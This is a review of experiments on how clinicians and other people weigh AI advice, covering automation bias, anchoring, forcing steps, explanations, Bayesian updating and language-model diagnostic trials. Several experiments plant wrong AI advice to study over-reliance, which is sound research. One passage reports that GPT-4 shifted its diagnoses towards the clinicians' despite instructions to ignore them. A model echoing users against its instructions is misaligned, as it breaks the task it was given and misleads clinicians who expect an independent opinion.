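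Rastogi and colleagues used a simple regression model, Fogliato and colleagues an image classifier from 2021, and Dratsch and colleagues no working AI. Newer studies have used real image-reading programs and compared how the same readers do with and without them. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. On the scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without the marks and 23% with them. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

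Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from the British breast screening programme examine 60 mammograms alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI. The readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on 14 cancers that the AI had missed, but their specificity rose from 21% to 39% on 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly marked.

If readers were simply pulled towards the AI's marks, the second result would have gone the other way. The scores may explain why it didn't. The program marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100, and a low score can reassure a reader. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) shows a normal mammogram with three marks, none scoring above 35. Six of the ten readers wrongly picked out an area on it when they read alone, and two did with the AI. An unmarked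 scan is also reassuring, and with a good program it should be. But Taib and colleagues had chosen many cases that the AI got wrong, including 14 of the 40 cancers, which it missed. A reader who trusted an unmarked scan as much as she would in her own clinic would therefore have trusted it too much here. Eye-tracking showed that readers made slightly fewer fixations per second on the missed cancers (0.44 instead of 0.47), which fits reduced effort at least as well as anchoring.

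Wrong output can mislead people even when the machine helps on balance. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. They distinguished the cancer cases from the others better with an approved commercial AI system than without it.

Rosbach and colleagues collected numerical estimates, so the weight experts gave the AI can be compared with the right weight. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI. Their estimates improved overall, but in 7% of the assisted assessments, an expert who had been on the correct side of a clinical cut-off moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, but it made the errors larger. The AI's estimate influenced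 the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and its influence was somewhat greater under time pressure.

Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, a term they use for any systematic shift towards the AI. The experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of about a half, which is what two independent and equally accurate parties should give each other, so the shift does not show that they moved too far. Part of it may not be due to the AI. Someone who looks again after two weeks makes new random errors, so where her first estimate was far off, her second will tend to be closer to an accurate AI's, whether or not she has seen the AI's estimate. A group that looked twice without the AI would have shown how much of the shift occurs without it.

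People don't always shift more towards good advice than towards bad. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an AI named treatment plans to consider or to avoid. When it wrongly warned against good plans, the share of participants' choices going to those plans fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Good and poor warnings did not differ significantly in how far they shifted choices, but with only three cases of each, the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

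### Answering before seeing the machine's answer

The simplest remedy for anchoring on someone else's answer is to make people commit to their own first. An experiment by Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, gives this remedy little support, although he recommends it to trainees as the easiest protection in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026).

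In that experiment, reported in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (2026), Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists grade 200 mammograms and secretly shifted 30% of the AI's grades by one category. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* (2026), radiologists who saw a shifted grade first followed it in 36.1% of cases. Those who graded first switched from a correct grade to the AI's wrong one in 33.9%. The true difference may be even smaller, because the first figure can include cases in which the radiologist would have chosen the wrong grade anyway.

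These radiologists changed their minds far more readily than the veterinary ones did, perhaps because moving by a single category feels like a small concession. People also sometimes change their minds because the machine shows them something they missed, rather than because they defer to it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists explained why they revised a grade after seeing an AI's output. Their reasons split fairly evenly between having overlooked something the AI pointed out, trusting the AI more than themselves, and other or unclear reasons. When only their confidence changed, it was usually because they trusted the AI.

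When answering first makes people less influenced by the machine, it does so even when the machine is right. Fogliato and colleagues compared radiologists who saw a classifier's output from the start with radiologists who answered first. On the findings where the researchers expected experts to agree most, those who saw the output from the start were right 96% of the time when the classifier was right and 62% when it was wrong. Those who answered first were right 94% and 66% of the time. If these small differences are real, answering first improves overall accuracy only when the classifier is wrong in more than a third of cases. Answering first took no more time overall, but the radiologists who did so found the classifier useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group.

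Late advice may also go unread. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an AI's recommendation appeared at the end of a spoken description of a medical emergency. In 134 of 408 decisions, the participant had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared.

### Steps that force people to think

Answering first is one of several *cognitive forcing functions*, which interrupt a quick decision to make the person reason about it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 online participants. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave suggestions with short explanations. It was right 75% of the time and otherwise failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate. Some participants saw its suggestion at once. Others saw it only after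 giving their own answer, after waiting 30 seconds, or if they clicked a button.

The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient. The middle column can be calculated from the other two because the AI was wrong in a quarter of cases.

| | All cases | AI right (implied) | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | about 40% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | about 72% | 8% |
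| With a forcing step | 57% | about 67% | 27% |

The forcing steps more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, although people still did much worse than those who had no AI. The steps did not significantly improve overall accuracy, because participants apparently lost about 5 percentage points when the AI was right. If people had behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong in 10% of cases, the steps would have lowered overall accuracy by 2 or 3 percentage points. On these rounded figures, the steps raise overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about one case in five. The three steps did not differ significantly from one another.

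Participants rated the systems with forcing steps as more complex, and those who liked and trusted a system most tended to do worst when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues also found that the benefit depended on *need for cognition*, which is how much someone enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing steps raised accuracy in naming both the right ingredient and its best replacement from 2% to 11% among people high in need for cognition. Among those low in it, accuracy rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

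Forcing steps can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such steps did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. A hospital that added these steps would slow down all its staff and mainly help those already inclined to think hard.

### Explanations

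In the meal experiment, participants who got an explanation with every suggestion picked the right ingredient in only 8% of the cases where the AI was wrong, even though an explanation should help people see when the machine's reasoning is faulty. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people rarely examine each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign that the machine is competent.

Explanations did much better in the experiment by Pesapane and colleagues. Heatmaps, which colour the areas of an image that most influenced the AI, roughly halved the share of shifted grades that misled the radiologists, from 36.1% to 17.8% when they saw the AI's grade first and from 33.9% to 17.2% when they answered first. But the radiologists had already read the same 200 mammograms twice, first unaided and then with the AI alone, so familiarity with the images may account for some of the improvement,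 even though the sessions were at least a month apart. Pesapane warns trainees that a heatmap shows which areas influenced the program but not why, and that it can make a wrong answer more convincing.

The effort of checking may explain why these results differ. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. A radiologist can inspect the patch marked by a heatmap in seconds, but a list of the carbohydrate in each suggested replacement does not show that the program has overlooked the rice. Models of limited attention also predict that an explanation helps if it makes the machine's errors easier to find.

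### Error rates, stakes and time to learn

Experimenters make the machine fail often because rare errors would yield too little data. The machine was wrong in 42% of cases in Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment, 30% of the main set in Dratsch and colleagues' study and 25% of cases in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. A program in daily use may err much less often and so mislead people less often in total. But people may follow a larger share of its errors, since they have less reason to check a machine that is more often right. None of these experiments varied the error rate, so they can't show which effect is larger.

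Many participants also had little at stake. Buçinca and colleagues paid theirs $2.50 for about 15 minutes, with a $3 bonus for the best performer in each batch. They excluded 49 of their 260 participants for repeatedly choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate. The veterinary radiologists were experts, but they had no patient histories and knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers.

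A session of 15 minutes, or even 40 X-rays, leaves little time to learn where a machine fails, but people's attitudes can shift even within that time. In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, the gap between the two groups in how often they found the classifier useful grew from less than 10 percentage points over the first five X-rays to as much as 30 points over the last five.

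## Experiments on how people weigh a prediction against their own information

The weight people should give a machine's answer depends on what they already know and how much the machine's evidence overlaps with that knowledge.

### How much weight a prediction deserves

In an invented example, 20% of the patients sent for an X-ray have pneumonia. A radiologist studies one patient's X-ray and puts the chance at 50%, so her reading has multiplied the odds of pneumonia by 4, from 1:4 to 1:1. A program then flags the same patient. It flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without, so its flag also multiplies the odds by 4. If its mistakes are unrelated to hers, the odds are now 4:1, an 80% chance of pneumonia. Averaging the two probabilities would give only 50%, because the flag alone also implies 50%.

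But she and the program have looked at the same picture. Suppose a hazy patch made her suspicious, and such patches also tend to make the program flag a patient. Of 100 patients to whom she gives a 50% chance of pneumonia, 50 have it. The program flags 40 of those 50, as before, but also 20 of the 50 healthy patients, where it would normally flag 10. A flagged patient now has a 40 in 60, or 67%, chance of pneumonia. If the program reacted only to the patch, it would flag all 100, and she should stay at 50%.

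The general rule is Bayes' rule in log-odds:

log-odds with the program = her own log-odds + ln[P(output, given disease and her evidence) / P(output, given no disease and her evidence)]

The discount for overlap comes from the words "and her evidence", which mean that she has to consider how often the program gives this output for patients who look like this one to her, rather than for patients in general.

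Overlap can even reverse the direction in which she should adjust her estimate. Suppose the program reports probabilities and usually gives about 60% to patients with such a patch. If it gives this patient 30%, she should lower her estimate below 50%, because 30% is low for a patient with a patch. This holds even though 30% is above the average patient's 20% and so seems to support pneumonia.

Numerical estimates need a similar correction. If the person's and the machine's errors have covariance C, the best weight on the machine changes from V_P/(V_P + V_M) to (V_P − C)/(V_P + V_M − 2C), where V_P and V_M are again the variances of their errors. For a person who is typically off by 10 points and a machine that is typically off by 5, the machine's weight is 0.8 if their errors are uncorrelated and rises to 1 if the correlation is 0.5, when the person's estimate adds nothing to the machine's.

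### Radiologists with and without predictions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, compared professionals with this standard. They recruited 227 radiologists, most through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and used 324 past cases from Stanford. Each radiologist read some X-rays with no other information, some with the patient's clinical history, some with an AI's predictions and some with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, a 2019 program called CheXpert, used only the X-ray, so the history was the radiologists' private information.

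For each chest condition, the radiologists gave a probability on a slider and said whether they would treat or follow up. Most (159) never saw the same patient twice. Another 33 read 60 patients in all four ways, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient, and 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. Because most chest conditions have no definitive test, Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing the answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

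CheXpert alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists did move their probabilities toward the AI's, shrinking the gap by 18%. They also took about 4% longer with the AI, which suggests that they were not putting in less effort. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%, though some of that gain may reflect the scoring, because the panel had also read the histories.

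Average accuracy stayed flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The radiologists became more accurate when the AI predicted with confidence that a condition was absent, and less accurate when its predictions were uncertain. Someone who updated correctly would not have become less accurate after seeing the uncertain predictions.

Agarwal and colleagues also report that the AI helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were confident that a condition was absent. This evidence is weaker because they sorted the cases by the radiologist's own reading without the AI. If that reading gave an answer near 0%, the answer could hardly change when the case was read again, except by rising.

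### Two errors in updating

To explain these results, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of the log-odds rule with two weights, using the cases that the same radiologist had read with and without the AI:

log-odds with the AI = b × (the AI's evidence) + d × (log-odds without the AI)

A radiologist who updated perfectly would have b and d equal to 1 and would discount the AI's evidence for its overlap with their own. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d. At that value of b, a flag that should multiply the odds by 4 multiplies them by only 1.4, so a radiologist who starts at 50% goes to 59% instead of 80%. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting of the AI's evidence *automation neglect*.

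The radiologists' other error was to treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own. The version of the model with no discount for overlap fitted their answers far better than the two versions with one. This error is a general form of the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues describe.

Only the second error, ignoring overlap, can explain why the AI did harm. A radiologist who allows for overlap but gives the AI too little weight moves her probability in the right direction but not far enough, so any decision she changes is one she should have changed. If she ignores overlap, she may move it the wrong way. In the hazy patch example, the program's 30% would take her from 50% to about 53.5% at the estimated weight, when she should have gone down. Similarly, when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists in the experiment raised their probabilities on average,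 when correct updating would have lowered them.

Agarwal and colleagues then sorted the readings by where a person who ignored overlap would go wrong. Error, measured as the distance between the reported probability and the panel's verdict of 0 or 1, averaged 0.22 across the experiment.

| Update by someone who ignores overlap | Share of readings | Change in error with the AI | Change with perfect updating |
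|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, but too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The observed changes, weighted by their shares, add up to almost exactly zero. Perfect updating would have reduced the error by about 0.08, or roughly a third.

These weights describe what the radiologists did, not how they reasoned. As Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge, a radiologist who updated correctly but held mistaken beliefs about the AI could produce the same pattern. Simply thinking the AI inaccurate is not an obvious explanation, since only 16% of the participants said afterwards that they did. Fear of being sued for a missed diagnosis doesn't fit well either, because it would make radiologists reluctant to lower their probabilities, and they did lower them when the AI was confident that a condition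 was absent.

### Dividing the cases

If people combine a prediction with their own information badly, a hospital might do better to rely on only one of the two for each case. Agarwal and colleagues used the AI's prediction to calculate whether each case was best assigned to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who sees the prediction. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 a case, treated a false positive as half as bad as a false negative, and varied the cost of a false negative.

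For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide nearly every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If it costs far more, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the prediction. If radiologists combined the prediction with their own information perfectly, hardly any case would go to a radiologist without the prediction. Dividing the cases to minimize costly errors would also save $4.90 worth of radiologists' time per patient, compared with radiologists working alone. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists should mostly work "next to as opposed to with AI".

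The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky supports dividing cases between people and the AI, but not hiding the AI's predictions from people. The best policy let the AI decide the cases where its confidence was high and gave people the rest, along with its predictions. Showing people the predictions added almost nothing to the gain from dividing the cases. In both experiments, most of the benefit came from letting the machine decide some cases alone, which is possible only where law and ethics allow it.

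The radiology calculation assigns cases by the AI's prediction alone, so it would miss a patient whose history contradicts a confident prediction. It also assumes that radiologists would behave as they did in the experiment, but they might read cases differently if they knew that they received only the ones the AI was unsure about.

### The same weight in every case

In the model of Agarwal and colleagues, people give the AI the same weight b in every case. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, argue that people do behave this way, and that it is a mistake whenever their private information matters in some cases but not others. They call this *naïve advice weighting*.

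Suppose an algorithm forecasts sales of 100 units for each of two products. A shop manager forecasts 120 for the first, though she has no information that the algorithm hasn't used. She forecasts 160 for the second because she knows about a promotion that is missing from the algorithm's data. If she averages her forecast with the algorithm's each time, she predicts 110 and 130. The right forecasts are 100 and 160, because the algorithm accounted for everything relevant to the first product and the promotion adds 60 units to sales of the second. She therefore gives the algorithm too little weight for the first product and too much for the second. Averaging in Meehl's example would likewise adjust the prediction only halfway for the professor's broken leg.

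Balakrishnan and colleagues asked people online to forecast demand for 20 products and showed them an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to give the algorithm's prediction the same weight each time, which raised their error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling people which facts the algorithm used, without revealing how it worked, reduced their error by 25%. In a third, steering people to adjust the algorithm's prediction using only their private information, instead of averaging it with their own prediction, reduced error by 34%.

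*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes a related change, in which an employer asks people how much the algorithm should adjust its prediction for facts that only they know, instead of asking for their own forecast. The paper proves, in simple theoretical models, that this gives more accurate predictions when people's judgements contain random error. In the example, the manager would answer "nothing" for the first product and "add 60" for the second, and the 20 units of error in her forecast of 120 would not enter the calculation.

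The radiologists knew that CheXpert used only the X-ray, but they still did not allow for the overlap between its information and their own. Knowing which facts a machine has used may therefore help less when those facts are contained in an image than when they form a short list, such as price and season.

### Knowing one's own ability

To weigh a prediction well, people also need to know how good their own judgement is. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, tested how much this matters. They showed 732 participants 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely each person pictured was to be over 21. For half of the photographs, 493 participants also saw an AI's estimate of this probability. The other 239 never saw one. The researchers told the 493 that the AI was better at the task than the average person but worse than the best.

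Caplin and colleagues measured each participant's accuracy and average confidence on the photographs judged without AI. They call someone well calibrated if the two are close. This is a looser standard than calibration at every level of probability, since too much confidence on some photographs can offset too little on others. Most participants were overconfident, by about 11 percentage points on average.

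Seeing the AI's predictions raised people's accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%, but 68% of those who saw them would have done better by copying all of them. People who were less accurate on their own gained more because they had more room to improve. Among equally accurate people, those who were better calibrated gained more, by 1.4 points for each standard deviation of calibration. People with low ability who knew it gained nearly 10 points.

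Overconfident people lost most on photographs where the AI was right, because they overrode it, while underconfident people lost most where it was wrong, because they followed it. Caplin and colleagues report a similar finding from *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms* (Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler, 2022), in which participants who were more confident in their hiring choices were less likely to replace them all with an algorithm's.

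Low-ability participants also tended to be the worst calibrated, so the people with the most to gain from the AI were often less able to use it well. The AI narrowed the gap in accuracy between the 75th and 25th percentiles by 34%. Caplin and colleagues calculate that the gap would have narrowed by 61% if everyone had been perfectly calibrated. No one has yet tested whether training people's calibration in this task narrows the gap further, and such training might not help if good calibration reflects some other skill.

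Experts may differ from people guessing ages online, so *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) applied the same analysis to the 227 radiologists. It used 15 findings for each X-ray, whereas Agarwal and colleagues had concentrated on two broad ones. Average accuracy rose only from 90.1% to 90.6% with the AI. Radiologists who were one standard deviation less accurate gained about 0.7 percentage points more, and those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained about 0.5 percentage points more.

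The result for calibration is fragile. It is strongest among the 35 radiologists who read every case first without the AI and then with it. Excluding these radiologists, the estimate is still positive but could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). The same is true under a stricter measure that compares confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence (p = 0.24).

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

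Long before these experiments, researchers disputed whether people reject advice because it comes from a machine. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey popularised the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. As Antoniou (2025) recounts in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, they found that people became less willing to rely on a forecasting algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperformed human forecasters. People often abandoned the algorithm even when it erred no more often than a person.

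Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite. In six experiments that measured the weight of advice, people moved further towards the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Logg and colleagues also cite an older study of logic problems, in which people agreed more with an argument if it was said to come from an "expert system", and a follow-up in which people kept this preference after seeing the system err.

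The two sets of findings conflict less than their names suggest, because they concern different comparisons. Logg and colleagues compared one adviser with another and found that people gave both too little weight. Someone can therefore prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's and still prefer her own judgement to either. Dietvorst and colleagues studied people who had seen the algorithm make mistakes. Those people had a reason to think less of it, though they often overreacted.

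People who underuse a good machine might dislike machines, underrate this one or overrate themselves. Counting how often people reject advice is not enough to tell which reason applies. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants identified aeroplanes with the help of an algorithm, and 45.1% of those from the general public and 44.4% of those at the US Military Academy at West Point rejected its correct advice. The paper calls this "algorithm aversion" but notes that it may partly reflect participants' confidence in their first answers.

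Antoniou tried to determine whether people mark down chatbots' answers because they dislike chatbots or because they expect the answers to be poor. Participants were told that five answers to economic questions came from human economists or from AI chatbots, and judged whether the answers were correct. Some questions had objective answers and others were matters of opinion. A penalty caused by low expectations should shrink when the answer itself gives clearer evidence of its quality, while a penalty caused by dislike would remain. Antoniou found no penalty. In theory, a belief that chatbots are more capable could have hidden a dislike of them, but Antoniou found no sign of this in the data. However, the participants were grading other people's answers and had no answer of their own to give up.

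People underuse predictions partly because they underrate the machine. Antoniou cites a 2024 experiment by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf in which information about an algorithm's performance made people more willing to rely on it, though they still used it too little. Earlier studies reviewed in *Beyond Predictions* (2025) found that showing people a high accuracy figure increased their trust, but making a model easier to interpret did not reliably do so.

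The remaining shortfall seems to come more from people's overconfidence in their own judgement, as in the fact-checking experiment and among most of Caplin and colleagues' participants. This evidence doesn't rule out that people dislike machines in more personal matters, or that some override them because of verification bias, having seen outcomes only in cases where they acted.

### Following too much and too little

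Many radiologists in the experiments with planted errors followed wrong suggestions, while those studied by Agarwal and colleagues gave the AI about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The same radiologist can do both. Suppose she puts the chance of a condition that 20% of patients have at 30%, and an AI with independent evidence puts it at 95%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she moves to 59% and changes her answer to yes. If the experimenter planted the 95% as an error, this counts as over-reliance. But she had every reason to believe the AI and should then have moved to 97%, so she also gave it too little weight.

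Some of the conflict therefore comes from how experimenters measure reliance. They can detect only over-reliance when they plant errors in the advice, and only under-reliance when the advice is correct. A wrong answer presented with confidence will mislead even sceptical people if it is extreme enough.

The rest depends on the task and on how people encounter the machine's answer. Someone who gives advice the same weight every time will follow it too much when she has private information and too little when she has none, so the mix of cases determines which mistake is more common in an experiment. People with little confidence in their own judgement, such as the inexperienced radiologists grading mammograms, are more likely to follow a wrong answer. People who have already committed to an answer may barely change it, like the veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the classifier's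 output.

An employer who urges staff to trust the machine more, or less, will correct one mistake and worsen the other. The manager with two products needed to move towards the algorithm's forecast for the first and away from it for the second, which had the promotion. She lacked a way to tell the two cases apart. Balakrishnan and colleagues gave their participants one by showing them which facts the algorithm had used.

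## Experiments with language models as advisers

Most of the machines in the experiments so far took in a fixed set of facts, such as an X-ray, and returned a number, a label or a mark on the image. A doctor using a *language model*, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, decides what to tell it and what to ask. Its reply can cover her whole judgement, from the likely diagnosis to the next test, and includes reasons written in fluent prose.

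This gives her new ways to lose the benefit of an accurate machine. She may leave out a symptom that would have changed the answer, or ask only about the disease she already suspects. The model may give a convincing wrong answer, or she may not believe a right one. "The machine alone" also becomes a less definite standard, because a language model's accuracy depends on who words the question. In these trials it usually means the model given the full case and a prompt that researchers prepared.

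### An early trial with physicians

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from late 2023 in which 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases were based on real patients and had never been published, so the model could not have memorised them. Half the physicians could use ChatGPT with GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. The other half could use Google, medical reference sites or anything else except a language model. For each case, physicians wrote down three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

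The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, based on only 18 answers, three for each case, but the gap between GPT-4 and the unaided physicians is too large to be explained by chance.

Goh and colleagues suspect that the physicians didn't know how to prompt the model. The researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts, whereas 8 of the 50 physicians had never used a language model. But the trial did not vary how physicians prompted the model, so it can't show whether they asked bad questions or ignored good answers.

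### What the user leaves out

Members of the public know even less about which facts matter. According to the current version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024), Bean and colleagues (2026) studied 1,298 lay participants and ten medical scenarios. People who used one of three language models were no better than a control group at deciding what to do next, and worse at naming the relevant conditions. The models did well on their own. Bean and colleagues attributed the gap partly to users and models exchanging incomplete information and partly to users' difficulty using the models' suggestions.

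Physicians also have to gather facts before any model can use them, a step that written cases skip. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, who answered only what the doctor asked. In about half of the consultations, a commercial assistant built on GPT-4o listened in, listed possible diagnoses and suggested further questions. The doctor's final three diagnoses included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% of those without it.

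A model can help even when it has only the information the doctor gathers, perhaps because this assistant also suggested what to ask. However, the comparison favors the assistant because the doctors working without it could not look anything up. The company that makes the assistant is also one of the study's listed affiliations.

### Right answers that users turn down

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested AI advice that doctors did not have to ask for. The trial recruited 97 doctors, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, to diagnose up to ten difficult cases. Doctors in the AI group answered first, then saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answers. Their final three diagnoses included the correct one in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for doctors without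 AI and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

In 178 cases, a doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. The doctors corrected only 85 (48%) of these answers. Only one of 69 right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. Although the doctors lost nothing by asking, they still fell 20 points short of the model, mainly because they rejected correct suggestions.

The AI group's first answers were right in 25.4% of cases, compared with 37.2% for the other group. The gap may be partly chance, but doctors who know a suggestion is coming also have less reason to work hard on a first answer, as models of limited attention predict. The rise from 25.4% to 57.5% therefore probably overstates what GPT-5 added, and comparing the two groups gives a better estimate.

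A stronger model helps less when users reject half of the correct suggestions. Suppose doctors alone are right in 40% of cases, adopt half of the correct suggestions they see after a wrong answer, and never abandon a correct answer. A model that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the doctor is, would raise their accuracy to 64%. A perfect model would raise it only to 70%. If doctors instead adopted 80% of the first model's correct suggestions, their accuracy would reach 78%.

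Models working alone have continued to become more accurate. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), OpenAI's o1-preview had a median score of 97% on the same six cases that Goh and colleagues used, although with so few cases its lead over GPT-4 could be due to chance. The share of correct suggestions that doctors adopt depends much more on the doctors and how they receive the advice than on the model's accuracy.

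### Separate opinions and training

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to improve how the advice reaches physicians. They gave 70 clinicians the same six cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The clinicians pasted in the full text of each case. The 27 clinicians in one group saw the model's opinion before giving their own, and the 43 in the other gave theirs first. The program then set the two opinions side by side, marked where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis. Clinicians could discuss the case with it before settling on an answer.

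In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, Qazi and colleagues trained 60 physicians in Pakistan to use language models, then gave a randomly chosen half access to one for up to six cases. The table compares the trials. The figures for Bentegeac and colleagues are the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis was among the three listed, while the others are scores for the whole written answer, so only figures in the same row can be compared.

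| Trial | Model | Physicians without it | Physicians with it | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, model first | GPT-4 with instructions | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, physician first | GPT-4 with instructions | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Qazi and colleagues, after training | A language model | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% |
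| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

Augmentation is clear in every row but the first, and complementarity appears in none.

Everett and colleagues credit their design for the gain, since GPT-4 alone did about as well as in the earlier trial. That is plausible, but the physicians in the two trials also differed. In their trial, 9% had never used generative AI, whereas 16% in the earlier trial had never used a language model. The clinicians who answered first also had a second look at each case, which might have helped them even without the model. A trial that randomly gave physicians either plain GPT-4 or the structured version would show whether the design caused the gain.

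GPT-4 also seems to have improved physicians' final diagnoses and choice of next steps, not just how fully they filled in the form. Those two parts were worth 4 of the 19 points, and the other 15 were for listing diagnoses and evidence. When clinicians answered first, their scores on the 4 points rose in 52 cases after they saw the model's opinion and fell in 12.

The two opinions were less separate than Everett and colleagues intended. In a sample of 58 cases, GPT-4's list included all three of the clinician's first diagnoses in 48% of cases where the clinician answered first, and in 3% where GPT-4 did. GPT-4 had apparently shifted its answers towards the clinicians', despite instructions to disregard them. A hospital could avoid this by having the model give its opinion before it receives the clinician's, and withholding that opinion from the clinician until she has answered.

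It is harder to judge whether training helps. Both groups in the trial by Qazi and colleagues were trained, so the trial measures the effect of a model on trained physicians, not the effect of training. The physicians without a model scored only 42.6%, which left far more room for improvement than in the American trials. Inexperienced users can gain as much even when such a course is not the obvious cause. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students with a language model picked the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for 34 students without one.

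### Deliberately wrong advice

The same training did not protect physicians from bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that included evaluating AI output critically. The researchers put serious errors into the advice offered to half of the physicians on three of the cases. These physicians scored 73.3% on average, while those offered unaltered advice scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

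That is an average over all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in each case that contained one. Physicians could also ignore the advice, and only about 70% of them consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than none.

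In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 trained physicians saw advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other half.

The traffic light made physicians pay attention and also gave them new evidence about which advice was wrong, because it averaged the ratings of three language models from different families. Models can more easily catch an error that researchers insert into another model's answer. The traffic light may work less well on mistakes that models make by themselves, because different models often make the same ones.

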